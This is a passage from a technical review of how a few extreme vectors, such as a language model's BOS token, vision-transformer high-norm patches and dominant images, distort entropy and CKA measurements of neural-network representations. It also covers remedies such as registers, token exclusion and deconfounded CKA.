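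The layer-to-layer changes in BOS norm and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The average for BOS norm and the next layer's sink rate was 0.58. The researchers note that Llama 3 8B is an extreme outlier because its BOS vector is very long in almost every layer. That leaves little change to correlate, which weakens the average and increases the spread. The −0.9 also needs some caution because the BOS norm in the other models jumps at only a few layers, and those layers can determine the whole correlation, much as one token did in the opening example.

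They checked the theorem's more specific prediction on 100 texts in Pythia 410M. In the middle layers, the largest squared singular value was almost equal to the squared BOS norm, with very little contribution from the alignment term, and the entropy was close to its upper bound. These results confirm that one row dominates the measurement, but we can infer almost nothing from them about the other rows. When $p$ is near 1, the bound is near 0, so the entropy has to be close to it whether or not the other tokens vary.

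The apparent compression depends on the ratio of the BOS vector's norm to the norms of the other token vectors, not on the BOS norm alone. Gemma 7B is an example. All its token vectors start out long, but the model then shortens the vectors of tokens other than BOS and lengthens them again in the late layers.

To test for causation, the team removed what the feed-forward block in the first layer of Llama 3 8B adds to the BOS token. The BOS token's norm then stayed within twice the norm of the other tokens, instead of growing to about 100 times as large. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate, which had been between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop in several stages. Removing one stage reduced the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it.

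The paper gives these entropies in bits, but they are probably fractions of the maximum, since its main plots show normalized entropy. The worked example supports this, because 0.10 nats out of a maximum of 4.6 is 0.02. If the entropies were in bits, the tokens in the altered model would still be highly compressed, and something other than BOS would have to be causing the compression.

The intervention therefore shows that massive activations cause the very low entropy, including in Pythia 410M, one of the models where Skean and colleagues had found the valley. The link to sinks is less general, since massive activations and sinks can occur separately in retrained models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also mention cases where sinks persisted even though the entropy had recovered.

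### Earlier findings that one long vector would explain

Skean and colleagues also measured entropy inside each layer. The normalized inputs and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks were only mildly compressed, but entropy dropped sharply after the block's output was added to the residual stream. They concluded that the residual connections filter out noise, though addition would be an unusual way to do that. Massive activations are a simpler explanation, since they stand out in the residual stream but not in the normalized inputs or in most blocks' outputs.

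This also means the next block never receives the compressed version. If we give every row in the example a length of 1, as normalization roughly does, BOS makes up 1% of the total again and the entropy returns to 4.61. Any compression that remains must come from the directions of the vectors.

BERT's entropy stayed high in all layers. Skean and colleagues attributed this to each token being able to attend to the whole text, which would reduce the need for compression. But BERT also applies LayerNorm at the end of each layer, so no token's vector can become 100 times as long as the others. A BERT-like model that normalizes before each block could help distinguish the two explanations. If it develops massive activations, the normalization explanation predicts an entropy valley even though every token can attend to the whole text.

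### Do the other tokens compress as well?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues see the valley as part of an organized, three-phase computation. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention mixes information between tokens. From there to about 85% of the depth, sinks limit the mixing and the model works with compressed representations. In the last layers, token norms become similar again and the model refines each token to make its prediction.

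They support this with measurements that don't depend on entropy in the residual stream. In the early layers, attention is spread over many tokens, and its normalized entropy averages above 0.7. That entropy falls to 0.3 or 0.4 after the massive activations appear. Linear classifiers work best when trained on activations from 25% to 75% of the way through the model. Next-word prediction improves until the last layer, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely improves until about halfway. These results do suggest that different layers have different functions.

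The idea that the compression itself helps is harder to accept. The paper proposes that a few dominant directions preserve the high-level context and discard redundant detail, but the most dominant direction is that of the BOS token, which carries no information about the text. Shi and colleagues also describe the first token's state as a collapse, but they mean that its vector becomes nearly identical across different texts, which can happen even when the other tokens in each text vary greatly.

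Middle layers can do well on embedding tasks without a valley. Skean and colleagues found that middle layers also outperform the last layer in BERT and in Mamba, a model without attention, though neither has a deep valley. They also found correlations between entropy and task performance across the layers of Pythia 410M, but both quantities change with depth, so depth could be a common cause.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that performance can be poor where entropy is low. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained for embeddings. On classification, retrieval and text similarity, performance dipped at 40% to 60% of the depth, around where entropy reached its minimum and began to recover. The best layers were usually among the last few. One of the embedding models showed a similar dip although its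 entropy stayed roughly constant, so entropy can't be the whole explanation.

The same study gives some evidence that the other tokens do change in the middle layers. A linear classifier could identify a token from its vector easily in early layers, less well in the middle, and somewhat better again later. The classifier is applied to each token separately, so a long BOS vector can't produce this result by itself. But the result doesn't show compression, because a model can make the original token harder to identify by replacing it with other information that takes up just as many dimensions.

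In *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), Yang and Song also argue that one extreme activation is not the full explanation. They compared texts at the same layer of the same model and tried to predict which would soon develop a sink. Adding five summaries of the singular values to measurements of current attention improved the predictions, most clearly two to three layers before the sink formed. In Qwen3, the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 both in the 10 texts that formed sinks at layer 3 and in the 40 that formed them at layer 7, so it can't explain the difference in timing.

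Their predictions also improved when they controlled for the largest activation and the first token's relative norm. But the first token remained in the table, and the improvement was uncertain on 372 new texts. The result suggests that activations reorganize more broadly before a sink forms, but it doesn't establish whether later tokens become compressed.

### The missing control

The obvious test is to delete the BOS row from $X$ and compute the entropy of the remaining rows. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't report this, and nobody else seems to have published it for these models. Their intervention comes close, since it removed the long vector and the entropy stayed near 0.5. But it also removed the attention sinks, so the other tokens' vectors may have differed from those in the intact model.

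*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) may contain an accidental version of the test. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, activations reached about 8,000, and one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, activations peaked at only 30 to 40, and explaining the same share of variance took hundreds of components at every depth. Yet Llama 3 8B's BOS vector is extremely long in almost every layer, so the sample most likely didn't include the BOS token. If so, Llama 3 8B has no such valley once we leave out that one token per text.

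Estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally, also suggest that there is no general collapse. They usually rely on distances between close neighbors, so one remote point has little influence. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that the dimension peaks in intermediate layers. The peak was much smaller for random text and absent in untrained models. In Pythia 6.9B, one of the six models with a valley, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) places the peak at layer 13 of 32, so intrinsic dimension is highest in the middle of the network, where the measure that shows the valley is lowest.

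These estimates can't replace the missing control, because they describe small-scale structure rather than the overall spread that entropy describes. They also vary between studies. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the dimension rises early and then falls toward the last layer, peaking at about 19 to 22 in six models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found that it falls with depth.

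Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote both the bottleneck account and the paper with the theorem. The paper with the theorem describes the bottleneck explanation as a hypothesis without causal evidence, but keeps the idea that compression helps with embedding tasks. LeCun, Shwartz-Ziv and their co-authors on the bottleneck account don't seem to have published a separate reply.

Deleting the first row won't always be enough, because *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that the token with the largest activations isn't always the first. Excluding tokens by their norm, or scaling every row to the same length before computing the entropy, is safer. Neither adjustment removes outlier dimensions, which can also concentrate the variance in a few directions. Models trained without massive activations would provide another test. If their middle layers still give the best embeddings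 but have no valley, the valley can't be what makes those layers useful.

### Comparing models and choosing layers by entropy

The same problem could affect comparisons between models. Skean and colleagues found higher entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math than in Qwen 2.5, and took this to mean that training on step-by-step reasoning preserves more context. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats a fall in entropy after fine-tuning as a sign that the model is filtering out redundant detail. In the worked example, lowering the BOS norm from 100 to 50 more than triples the entropy, from 0.10 to 0.34, and raising it again reverses the change. Nobody has shown that a change in BOS norm caused the entropy difference in either comparison.

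Entropy may still be useful for choosing layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used it for speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. The small model receives activations from a few layers of the large one. With three layers chosen for high joint entropy, Qwen3-4B accepted 1.6% to 2.2% more drafted tokens than with the standard choice of layers. The layers with the lowest joint entropy gave the worst results.

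For Llama 3.1 8B, however, they needed a special rule that any layer chosen on its own must come from the second half of the network, because entropy was high in the first layer and then dropped sharply. A BOS vector that becomes very long after the first layer would produce this drop. To compute the entropy that guides the selection, they use only the 30% of tokens at which the model is least certain what comes next. This removes the distortion only if the BOS token is among those they discard.

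## High-norm patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers also develop very long vectors, but these occur in background patches whose location varies between images, so leaving out the first token doesn't remove them. These patches badly disrupted a published method that uses correlations to find objects.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches. Each patch contains 588 numbers (three colors per pixel), which a learned matrix maps to a vector of several hundred coordinates or more. The model also adds a token called CLS, whose final vector usually represents the whole image. The model has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other.

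### Finding objects without labels

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, introduced LOST, which locates an object by comparing the patches of a single image. It describes each patch by its keys in the last attention layer of DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, and then works in four steps:

1. Connect two patches if the dot product of their vectors is zero or more.
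2. Choose the patch with the fewest connections as the seed.
3. Take the 100 patches with the fewest connections and keep those connected to the seed.
4. Mark every patch whose dot products with the kept patches sum to zero or more, and draw a box around the marked region that contains the seed.

LOST assumes that object patches resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and that the object covers less of the image than the background does. An object patch should therefore have few connections to other patches. With DINO, LOST found an object in 61.9% of the images in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photo collection.

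DINOv2 is a stronger successor to DINO, but LOST found an object in only 35.3% of the same images when it used DINOv2's keys. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to a few patches with very large norms.

### Which patches grow, and when

In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a norm below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm patches began to differ from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and they appeared only after the first third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest (about 300 million parameters and up) developed them.

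High-norm patches tend to appear where a patch looks like its neighbors, as in a uniform background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single patch vectors to find out what they contain. The linear models identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from a normal patch and 22.8% from a high-norm patch. But they identified the type of aircraft in a photo 17.1% of the time from a normal patch and 79.1% from a high-norm patch, compared with 87.3% from the CLS token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the vision transformer reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

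*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) reproduced the main results for the largest DINOv2, but also found high-norm patches in smaller models of other families, including OpenCLIP-B, which is trained on captioned images. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine whether they appear. The pattern also changes in models that process an image at several resolutions. In one of these, PVT-b2, the positions of high-norm patches could be recovered perfectly from the patches themselves.

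The reproduction also reports that DINOv2-L has patches that attract a lot of attention without having large norms. This may be because the team measured the norms after the last block. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in that block, so they used the layer before it.

### How a few background patches mislead LOST

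The direction of the high-norm vectors is probably the main problem for LOST. LOST connects patches based on the sign of their dot products, and doubling a vector's length doesn't change that sign. Darcet and colleagues added a constant to all dot products, though, which makes length matter somewhat.

Suppose an image has 780 ordinary background patches, 200 object patches and 20 high-norm patches, and each group has positive dot products only within itself. Counting itself, a background patch has 780 connections, an object patch 200 and a high-norm patch 20. LOST chooses a high-norm patch as the seed because it has the fewest connections, and keeps only the other high-norm patches in the third step. The final box surrounds a small piece of background because LOST cannot distinguish a few patches with a common cause from a small object.

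To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added registers, extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. The model can use them during its computation, and researchers discard them at the output. Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without registers, including DeiT-III, which learns from labeled images, and ran LOST on each.

| Model | Photo collection | Without registers | With registers |
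|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | VOC 2007 | 35.3% | 55.4% |
| DINOv2 | COCO 20k | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| DeiT-III | VOC 2007 | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| DeiT-III | COCO 20k | 10.7% | 25.1% |
| OpenCLIP | VOC 2007 | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| OpenCLIP | COCO 20k | 31.0% | 27.9% |

Registers also removed OpenCLIP's high-norm patches, but didn't improve its LOST results. For this model, LOST used the attention values instead of the keys, and the matrix that computes the values seems to filter out whatever the high-norm patches share. A common cause in the residual stream therefore doesn't have to affect every quantity computed from it.

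Registers helped trained classifiers much less than they helped LOST. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photos, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. A trained classifier can learn to give little weight to a misleading direction, whereas LOST uses every coordinate as it is.

### One large coordinate is enough

High-norm patches from different images can also look almost identical. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, came across this while trying to store activations with fewer bits, which is difficult when a few values are huge. They give a short proof of why it happens. Take any two vectors $x$ and $y$ and add the same number $C$ to coordinate $i$ of both. Their cosine similarity becomes

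$$\frac{x\cdot y+C(x_i+y_i)+C^2}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2+2Cx_i+C^2}\,\sqrt{\|y\|^2+2Cy_i+C^2}}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $C^2$ leaves 1 in each, plus terms that shrink to zero as $C$ grows. The cosine therefore approaches 1 for any $x$ and $y$. If the large values are in different coordinates, the numerator has no $C^2$ term and the cosine approaches 0. If they are in the same coordinate but have opposite signs, it approaches −1.

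Kim and colleagues compared vectors from 64 ImageNet images in SigLIP-B/16, another model trained on images and text. The vectors were the neurons' values inside a feed-forward block, just before the projection back to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.26 for normal patches and 0.89 for the patches with the largest values.

A moderate shared value can produce this difference. If two vectors of equal length start with a cosine similarity of 0.26, adding a shared coordinate 2.4 times that length raises it to 0.89.

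As with outlier dimensions, high-norm patches can have a high cosine similarity and still differ in content. For example, a classifier could recognize types of aircraft from a single high-norm patch in DINOv2.

### Adding registers without retraining

Jiang and colleagues found that a few neurons create the high-norm patches. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the large norms appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons have consistently high values at these patches. In DINOv2-L, they appear after the feed-forward block of layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons have consistently high values there. The neurons' output weights are concentrated in a few coordinates, much like those of the neurons that produce massive activations in Llama.

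To test whether these neurons control the location of the large norms, the team copied each neuron's highest value to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The large norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the attention from CLS. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even with equally high values.

Jiang and colleagues used the same method to move the large norms out of the image patches. They added one token, initially all zeros, and moved the neurons' high values there. With this untrained register, LOST's score for DINOv2 on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% for a version trained with registers. Retraining changes the whole network, so the trained version might have scored higher simply because it was a better model. Here the weights stayed the same, so the improvement is much stronger evidence that the high-norm patches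 caused most of LOST's failure.

Another experiment showed that a patch loses its local content when its norm becomes high. Some models misclassify an object if someone writes another object's name on it. When the team moved the large norms onto the written words, the success rate of this attack on CLIP fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the words.

### Do registers remove the driver?

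Adding registers mostly moves the unusually long vectors from the patches to the registers. In a DINOv2 model trained with four registers, Darcet and colleagues found no unusually long patch vectors, but some registers had very long ones. In a model with a single register, classifying aircraft types from that register was 71.1% accurate, compared with 73.3% from high-norm patches in the model without one. Su and colleagues likewise describe registers as relocating the attention sink. Kim and colleagues found that with trained registers, the extreme values appear in layer 2 instead of the middle layers. They suggest that a model needs several layers to recognize which patches are uninformative, but can use a register immediately.

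The large norms serve a purpose. When Jiang and colleagues set the responsible neurons to zero in OpenCLIP without adding a register, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Giving each head a fixed extra key and value, averaged from the register over 1,000 images, restored accuracy to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens remained in any layer. A constant could therefore replace the high-norm tokens, as it could replace massive activations in language models.

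A constant isn't always enough to prevent large norms, though. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that high-norm patches returned during training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Four registers eliminated them, but an attention bias and gates on the values only reduced them. Jiang and colleagues' bias worked completely, perhaps because they had also switched off the neurons.

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, tried to stop the process earlier. They studied the background patches that later attract the most attention from CLS, using 100 images in DINOv2-L. These patches first attend strongly to CLS, with a peak of 40% in layer 15. Their norms rise sharply around layer 17, and CLS begins to concentrate on them around layers 18 to 20. This order fits the idea that the neurons in layer 17 may respond to what the patches have copied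 from CLS.

They then limited how much attention any patch could give CLS and redistributed the excess among the other tokens.

| Limit on attention to CLS | Norm of affected patches | Norm of other background patches | Share of CLS's attention on affected patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 28.6% |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 24.7% |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 13.9% |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 11.5% |

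Without registers, completely blocking attention to CLS cut the norms of the high-norm patches by 76%. The average norm of other patches also fell slightly, so the large norms didn't move elsewhere in the image. But the affected patches still had norms about 2.5 times those of other background patches, so attention to CLS can't be the only cause.

### What registers leave behind in the other patches

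Adding registers barely changes the information in the normal patches, at least in Darcet and colleagues' tests. A linear model could identify a normal patch's position 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with them. Researchers who study what individual patches encode can therefore probably discard the registers and analyze the patches as usual.

Correlations between patches need more care, because discarding registers at the output doesn't remove what they added to the patches in earlier layers. If two patches both attend to a register, each receives part of its value vector, and this shared part can make them correlated.

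*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) provides evidence that the registers' contribution is nearly the same for every image. Setting the registers to zero in a small DINOv3 model reduced classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with registers from other images left accuracy at 62.0%, and the patch vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the originals. In DINOv2 the similarity was 0.952, so its registers' contribution varies somewhat more between images. The registers may hold information about the image, but these models hardly use it on the tasks tested.

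The same study found that patches in models with registers vary along fewer directions. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions along which the patches of one image vary, was 13.5 in a small DINOv2, 8.7 in the version with registers and 4.0 in DINOv3. Parodi and colleagues think registers take over global computation, which leaves the patches with less to represent. A shared contribution from the registers could also lower the effective rank. DINOv3 also differs in its training, patch size and position encoding, so its lower figure can't be attributed to registers.

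This result may not carry over to larger models. DINOv2 models of this size don't develop high-norm patches, so registers had none to remove. In a large model without registers, 2% of patches with a norm of 523 would supply about two thirds of the total squared norm if the others had a norm of 54. Such patches could greatly reduce the effective rank, as a high-norm BOS vector does in language models, and adding registers might raise it.

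Registers can also differ in how much information they carry. In image generators, *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the registers with the highest norms carried the least information about the image, while those with moderate norms carried much more. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model for video, keeps its registers for later tasks because they summarize the whole sequence. Removing only the tokens with the highest norms may therefore leave others that pass the same global information to many patches.

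A researcher could check for such an effect by removing the directions of the registers' value vectors and recomputing the patch correlations. Subtracting the average patch vector would be simpler, but it would leave some of the shared part if patches attend to the registers by different amounts.

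## Comparisons of layers and networks driven by a few images or by the inputs

In large image classifiers, dozens of consecutive layers can look almost identical. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found this by computing CKA for every pair of layers in a network and plotting the scores as a heatmap. They studied ResNets, convolutional networks whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, much as a transformer's do. As the networks became deeper or wider, a large square of very high scores, which they called the block structure, appeared in the heatmap, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages.

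The main networks had 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard width, and were trained to sort the small photos in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Blocks also appeared in networks without the running sum, and in narrower networks trained on fewer images. A network's size relative to its training data therefore seems to matter more than its absolute size.

Inside a block, the first principal component held most of the variance and was nearly the same in every layer. Removing it from the activations almost eliminated the block. When the team retrained the same architecture from a different random seed, the new network also had a block, but CKA between the two blocks was very low. It was unclear why a component that stayed so stable across a network's layers would differ so much between networks.

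The team suggested that the layers in a block might be redundant. Linear classifiers trained on successive layers barely improved inside the block, and deleting parts of the middle stage had little effect on accuracy.

### A few images produce the blocks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small group of images. They measured how far each test image's activations extend along the first principal component. Most images had small values, but some had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. They called the images with these large values dominant datapoints.

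The dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed. Networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of tissue scans, responded to clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots. The layers in a block shared a first component because the same images dominated throughout the block, and blocks didn't match across seeds because the dominant images differed between networks.

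Leaving out the 10% most dominant images eliminated the block in all three 164-layer networks tested, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough. The dominant images had therefore made the 2020 heatmaps misleading, at least for anyone who took a block to mean that its layers arrange images in general the same way. The evidence for redundancy is less affected, because the linear classifiers and the deletions didn't rely on CKA.

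To check that background color was the cause, the team filled a whole image with the color of its top left pixel. These solid-color images produced larger activations than the dominant images they came from. The network that preferred blue and the one that preferred white each responded much less to a solid image of the other's preferred color.

A heatmap with block structure can also stay stable while the network changes. In a 110-layer ResNet, the heatmap barely changed after epoch 20 of 300, but the set of dominant images kept changing until much later.

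### Why long vectors count so heavily

The activations of dominant images are long vectors that point in similar directions, like those of high-norm patches. If an image's vector is 10 times as long as the others in both layers, it contributes 100 times as much variance to each layer. CKA multiplies the two layers' variances, so that image counts 10,000 times as much in the comparison.

Suppose we compare two layers on 1,000 images. In both layers, the same 10 images have vectors of length $m$ along a single direction. The other 990 vectors have length 1 and spread evenly over 99 other directions, but the two layers arrange them in unrelated ways. After centering, the variance is proportional to $9.9m^2$ for the shared component and to 10 for each of the others.

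| Length $m$ of the 10 vectors | Shared component's part of the variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.99 |
| 30 | 90% | 0.9999 |

Without those 10 images, CKA is about 0.10 in every row. Even in the third row, where those images' vectors are only 10 times as long as the rest, the layers would appear to agree almost perfectly while disagreeing about 99% of the images. The second row may be more worrying in practice, because a component with 8% of the variance wouldn't stand out.

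The same weighting can make similar networks look different. Suppose the two layers come from different networks, each with its own 10 dominant images and $m=10$. CKA is then about 0.01, even if both networks arrange the other 980 images identically. Low CKA between blocks from different seeds is therefore weak evidence that the networks learned different things.

Under the formula for CKA, one extreme image could have the same effect as 10 extreme images, much as one BOS token can dominate the singular values of a text's activations. Nguyen and colleagues used an estimator that leaves out each image's dot product with itself, which makes a lone extreme image count far less. The estimator doesn't help against a group of extreme images, because it keeps the dot products between them.

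*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) shows that canonical correlation analysis, an older measure, adds up the same squared overlaps between components without weighting them by variance. Under that measure, the shared component in the example would count no more than any of the other 99.

Researchers can also exploit this sensitivity. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) and related papers showed that shifting a subset of the points can change CKA almost at will without changing the network's behavior.

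Researchers still use high CKA between late layers as evidence about what those layers do. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) takes it as a sign that late layers refine the features only slightly, while noting that it doesn't prove the layers are identity mappings. A few dominant inputs could produce the same scores. Nobody has shown that this happened in that paper, but recomputing CKA without the longest vectors would be an easy check.

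### Other kernels, and other ways to remove the blocks

CKA can use measures of similarity other than the dot product, which are called kernels. In 2022 Nguyen and colleagues compared three.

| Kernel | Similarity of images with activations $x$ and $y$ | Effect of dominant images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x\cdot y$ | Pairs of dominant images outweigh all other pairs |
| Cosine | $x\cdot y/(\lVert x\rVert\lVert y\rVert)$ | Images split into a dominant group and an ordinary group |
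| RBF | $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ | Dominant images look unlike all others, including each other |

The linear kernel gave the strongest blocks, but they also appeared with the cosine and RBF kernels. The cosine kernel ignores length, but two layers that both separate blue backgrounds from everything else will still come out as similar. The RBF kernel treats all distant points as about equally dissimilar, and dominant images are usually far from each other because their lengths differ. Removing the dominant images eliminated the blocks under every kernel.

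Another drawback of a narrow RBF kernel is that its scores depend more on which images are chosen than linear CKA scores do. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the kernel's scores varied more between random samples of 30,000 images than linear CKA scores did between samples of 10,000.

Excluding the dominant images requires a cutoff, and the right cutoff varies between networks. In a batch of 128 images, 14 were dominant in a wide 38-layer network and only 2 in a 164-layer one. Excluding them also discards some real similarity between layers, since every layer in the block responds to background color. Removing the first principal component keeps all the images, but also deletes any variation among the ordinary images along that direction.

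Changes to training can also prevent the blocks. Randomly changing the colors of training images reduced them, and penalizing the network whenever the first component held more than 20% of a layer's variance eliminated them without lowering accuracy. With the penalty, the accuracy of a 224-layer network on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, rose from 74.0% to 75.2%. These networks evidently don't need a dominant component to classify well. Networks trained with the penalty were also more similar across seeds, as the example above would predict, although the penalty may have changed more than the influence of the dominant images.

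All these experiments used large networks and small datasets. Nguyen and colleagues left open whether the same thing happens in language models and other models trained on much larger and more varied data.

### Random networks that look more alike than trained ones

Two networks can also look similar because they receive the same inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, started from an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. They made two random networks by adding noise with a variance of 1 to every parameter, using different noise for each network. The CKA in the first layer was 0.99 between the two random networks, but only 0.95 between the pretrained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

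This happens because a random layer largely preserves the similarities between its inputs. If $W$ is a matrix of independent random weights with mean zero, the dot product of two transformed images is

$$(Wx)\cdot(Wy)=x^{\top}W^{\top}W\,y.$$

When $W$ has many rows, $W^{\top}W$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the dot product of $Wx$ and $Wy$ is close to a multiple of $x\cdot y$. Two random layers therefore produce nearly the same table of dot products, up to scale, and CKA compares only those tables. The similarities among the inputs are a common cause of both tables.

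Cui and colleagues remove it by residualization, applied to the tables rather than to the activations:

1. Compute the dot products between all pairs of raw images, which gives a table $K^0$. Do the same with each network's activations to get $K^1$ and $K^2$.
2. Find the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits $K^1$. Its coefficient is $\alpha_1=\langle K^0,K^1\rangle/\langle K^0,K^0\rangle$, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.
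3. Subtract it, leaving $K^1-\alpha_1K^0$, and treat $K^2$ in the same way.
4. Set any negative eigenvalues of the remainders to zero and rescale, because a table of dot products can't have negative eigenvalues.
5. Compute CKA between the two remainders.

The adjusted score was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which reverses the original order.

A simple model shows how both sets of scores can be right. In it, each network's table is the input table, with squared size 1, plus a remainder with squared size $r$. If the cosine between the two remainders is $c$, the raw score is $(1+cr)/(1+r)$ and the adjusted score is $c$ (ignoring the eigenvalue step). The raw score is 0.99 with $c=0.43$ and $r=0.018$, and 0.95 with $c=0.72$ and $r=0.22$. On this reading, the random networks had higher raw scores because they changed the inputs less, although their changes were less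 alike.

This demonstration used only 20 images, which may also account for part of the 0.99. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* explains that ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are many more coordinates than inputs.

### Where the correction stops working

In a larger test of the adjustment, Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the ImageNet network on the CIFAR-10 test set. They counted a pair as detected if its similarity was clearly above that of random networks, which they made by adding heavy noise or by shuffling the weights.

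| Part of the network | Raw CKA: noise / shuffled | Adjusted CKA: noise / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Block 2 | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Block 3 | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Block 4 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| Block 5 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% |
| Block 6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% |
| Blocks 7 and 8 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The adjustment helps a great deal in blocks 3 and 4 but hardly at all in later blocks. This may be because it assumes that the inputs add a fixed multiple of their own similarity table to each layer's table, which is plausible near the input but less so after more non-linear layers. However, adding squares and higher powers of the input similarities barely improved the fit, so a more flexible curve isn't enough. Alternatively, the deep layers may really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes of objects. The test can't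 separate these explanations because it relies on the assumption that the trained networks should look alike.

Cui and colleagues also tried regressing out the previous layer's table instead of the input's. Detection in block 5 rose from 4% to 78% against shuffled networks, but in block 4 it fell from 100% to 42% against noisy ones. The previous layer is a mediator between the input and the current layer, so this version removes whatever the network has already computed, including features that two trained networks learned in common. Regressing out the input's table can also discard real similarity. If two networks both learned to preserve the similarities between images because their task requires it, the regression removes that shared solution as if it were an artifact.

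Adjusting CKA helps much more for some questions than for others. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and checked whether it changed less when the new data were more similar to English. The rank correlation was −0.36 with raw CKA and 0.92 with adjusted CKA. When they used similarity between networks to predict similar accuracy on corrupted images, the adjustment raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

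*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) used the adjusted score and still found that the networks it compared had almost identical representations in their early layers and less similar ones in deeper layers. Shared inputs are therefore not the only reason early layers look alike.

The regression probably wouldn't remove the blocks that Nguyen and colleagues found. An image's activations can be orders of magnitude longer than the median even when the image itself is a much less extreme input, and no single multiple of the input table can reproduce that difference. A researcher who suspects both causes would have to adjust for both.

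### What shuffling the images can correct

In the earlier example, the layers were unrelated, but CKA was still about 0.10 after we removed the dominant images. This chance similarity grows with the number of directions relative to the number of images (here 99 and 990). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that it makes wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks also look more alike when researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from.

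Their remedy is to repeatedly shuffle the order of the images in one network, recompute the score each time, and keep only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling produces. If the researcher reports a maximum over layers, each shuffled run must take the maximum too. They applied this method to the claim that networks converge on the same representation of the world as the networks get larger, even when some learn from images and others from text. The convergence shown by measures like CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbors remained.

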